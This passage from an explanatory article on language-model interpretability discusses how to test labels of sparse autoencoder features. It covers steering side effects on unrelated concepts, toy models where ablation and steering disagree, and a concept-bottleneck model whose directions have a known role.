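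These tests rule out only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. Steering can also damage the text so much that the label's prediction appears to fail. In *Steering grids*, pushing a feature labelled "metaphysical questions" to +1000 reduced the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary to 1.4%, but 88.9% of the outputs were word loops or nonsense, so the drop is weak evidence that the label is reversed. Testing several strengths and both signs, as the self-disclaimer experiment did, helps only if the researcher also checks the quality of the text.

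### Effects on unrelated concepts

A label also implies what steering should leave unchanged. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with generated sentences that vary in voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and controlled how strongly pairs of concepts were correlated in the sentences.

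The features looked well separated because most were activated by only one concept, although the information about each concept was usually spread over several features. Mueller and colleagues then clamped the feature that seemed to contribute most to each concept at five times its maximum and measured the effects with probes at the last layer. The target concept became more likely, as expected, but many unrelated concepts changed too.

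The selectivity score divides the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on the other concepts. Eleven of the twelve averages were between 0.25 and 0.33. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are summed over several concepts, so each one may be smaller than the intended effect. The best individual features scored much higher, above 1 in some of the autoencoders.

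Training the autoencoder on sentences where two concepts almost always appeared together made little difference to these results, so correlations in its training data are unlikely to be the main cause. But the language models had learned from ordinary text, where sentiment and subject area may well be related, and the clamping values were far above normal.

When the researchers steered two features at once, the effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. This made the side effects predictable, even though the labels did not mention them. A feature can change concepts other than its own even when the directions are nearly perpendicular and their effects add up.

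This test can show that a label leaves out part of what steering does, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the direction, because a direction the model relies on can have many effects and an unused one can have a narrow effect. The study also covers only four concepts in simple, artificial sentences. Repeating the comparison at natural strengths would be more informative about use.

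### Checking the tests where the answer is known

Nobody has a list of the directions that an ordinary language model uses. Small artificial models avoid this problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, published in July 2026, describes a model that compresses 32 inputs into 8 numbers and reconstructs the inputs from them. The model learned to represent 22 of the inputs well, and its weights show which direction stands for each of those 22.

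The experimenter trained sparse autoencoders on the 8 numbers and matched each known direction to the nearest decoder direction. In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 known directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. For two of them, the matching feature never fired on 500 samples that contained the input, so setting it to zero had no effect. Yet steering with the correct sign raised the intended outputs 310 and 203 times as much as the average of the other outputs.

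The cause was a pair of inputs that the model stores at opposite ends of the same line. The autoencoder learned one feature for the line, but the feature fires for only one end because its activation cannot be negative. Steering backwards along the decoder direction produces the input at the other end. A label based on that steering result would be wrong about when the feature fires.

In this example, the model uses the direction, but ablating the feature doesn't show this because the feature is active only when the activation's value along the direction is toward one end. Removing the activation's whole component along the direction would show it. A researcher should therefore ablate the direction as well as the feature before concluding that the model doesn't need the direction.

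According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of well-matched features in a deliberately poor autoencoder never fired. That figure is 17 of 22 nearest matches, but only one of the 17 met the cosine threshold of 0.90. In a later run under stricter conditions, 3 of the 18 matches that met the threshold never fired.

It is unclear how often this happens in real models. On GPT-2 Small, with 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5, the same procedure found matches for only seven concepts, and one of the seven features never fired on its concept. The concept directions were estimates from small sets of prompts, and one decoder direction was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The toy model shows that ablation and steering can disagree completely, but its rates don't carry over to real models.

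Another approach is to build a language model whose concept directions have a known role. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues described Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that learns to fill in masked words. They started with a library of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled the training text with them, and placed a layer of concepts just before the output step. The score of a word y is then

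score(y) = sum of the concepts' contributions to y + remainder

The model computes its output with these concept directions, so it uses them regardless of how anyone later interprets them. Changing a concept's contribution to the sum changes the word's score by exactly the same amount.

The labels can still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model uses the direction, and the formula correctly predicts the effect of changing it, but the label leaves out part of what the direction represents. The remainder can also contain information that no concept covers. The layers that compute the concepts may be as hard to understand as those of any other model.

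Researchers could use models like this to measure the probabilities assumed in the Bayesian example. They could steer along directions with a known role and along others without one, then count how often each kind produces text that fits a proposed label. The results may not apply to Claude or Llama, which were not trained to organise their activations around a fixed list of concepts. In those models, directions that can steer the output but that the model itself does not use may be more common, or harder to tell from the directions it does use.
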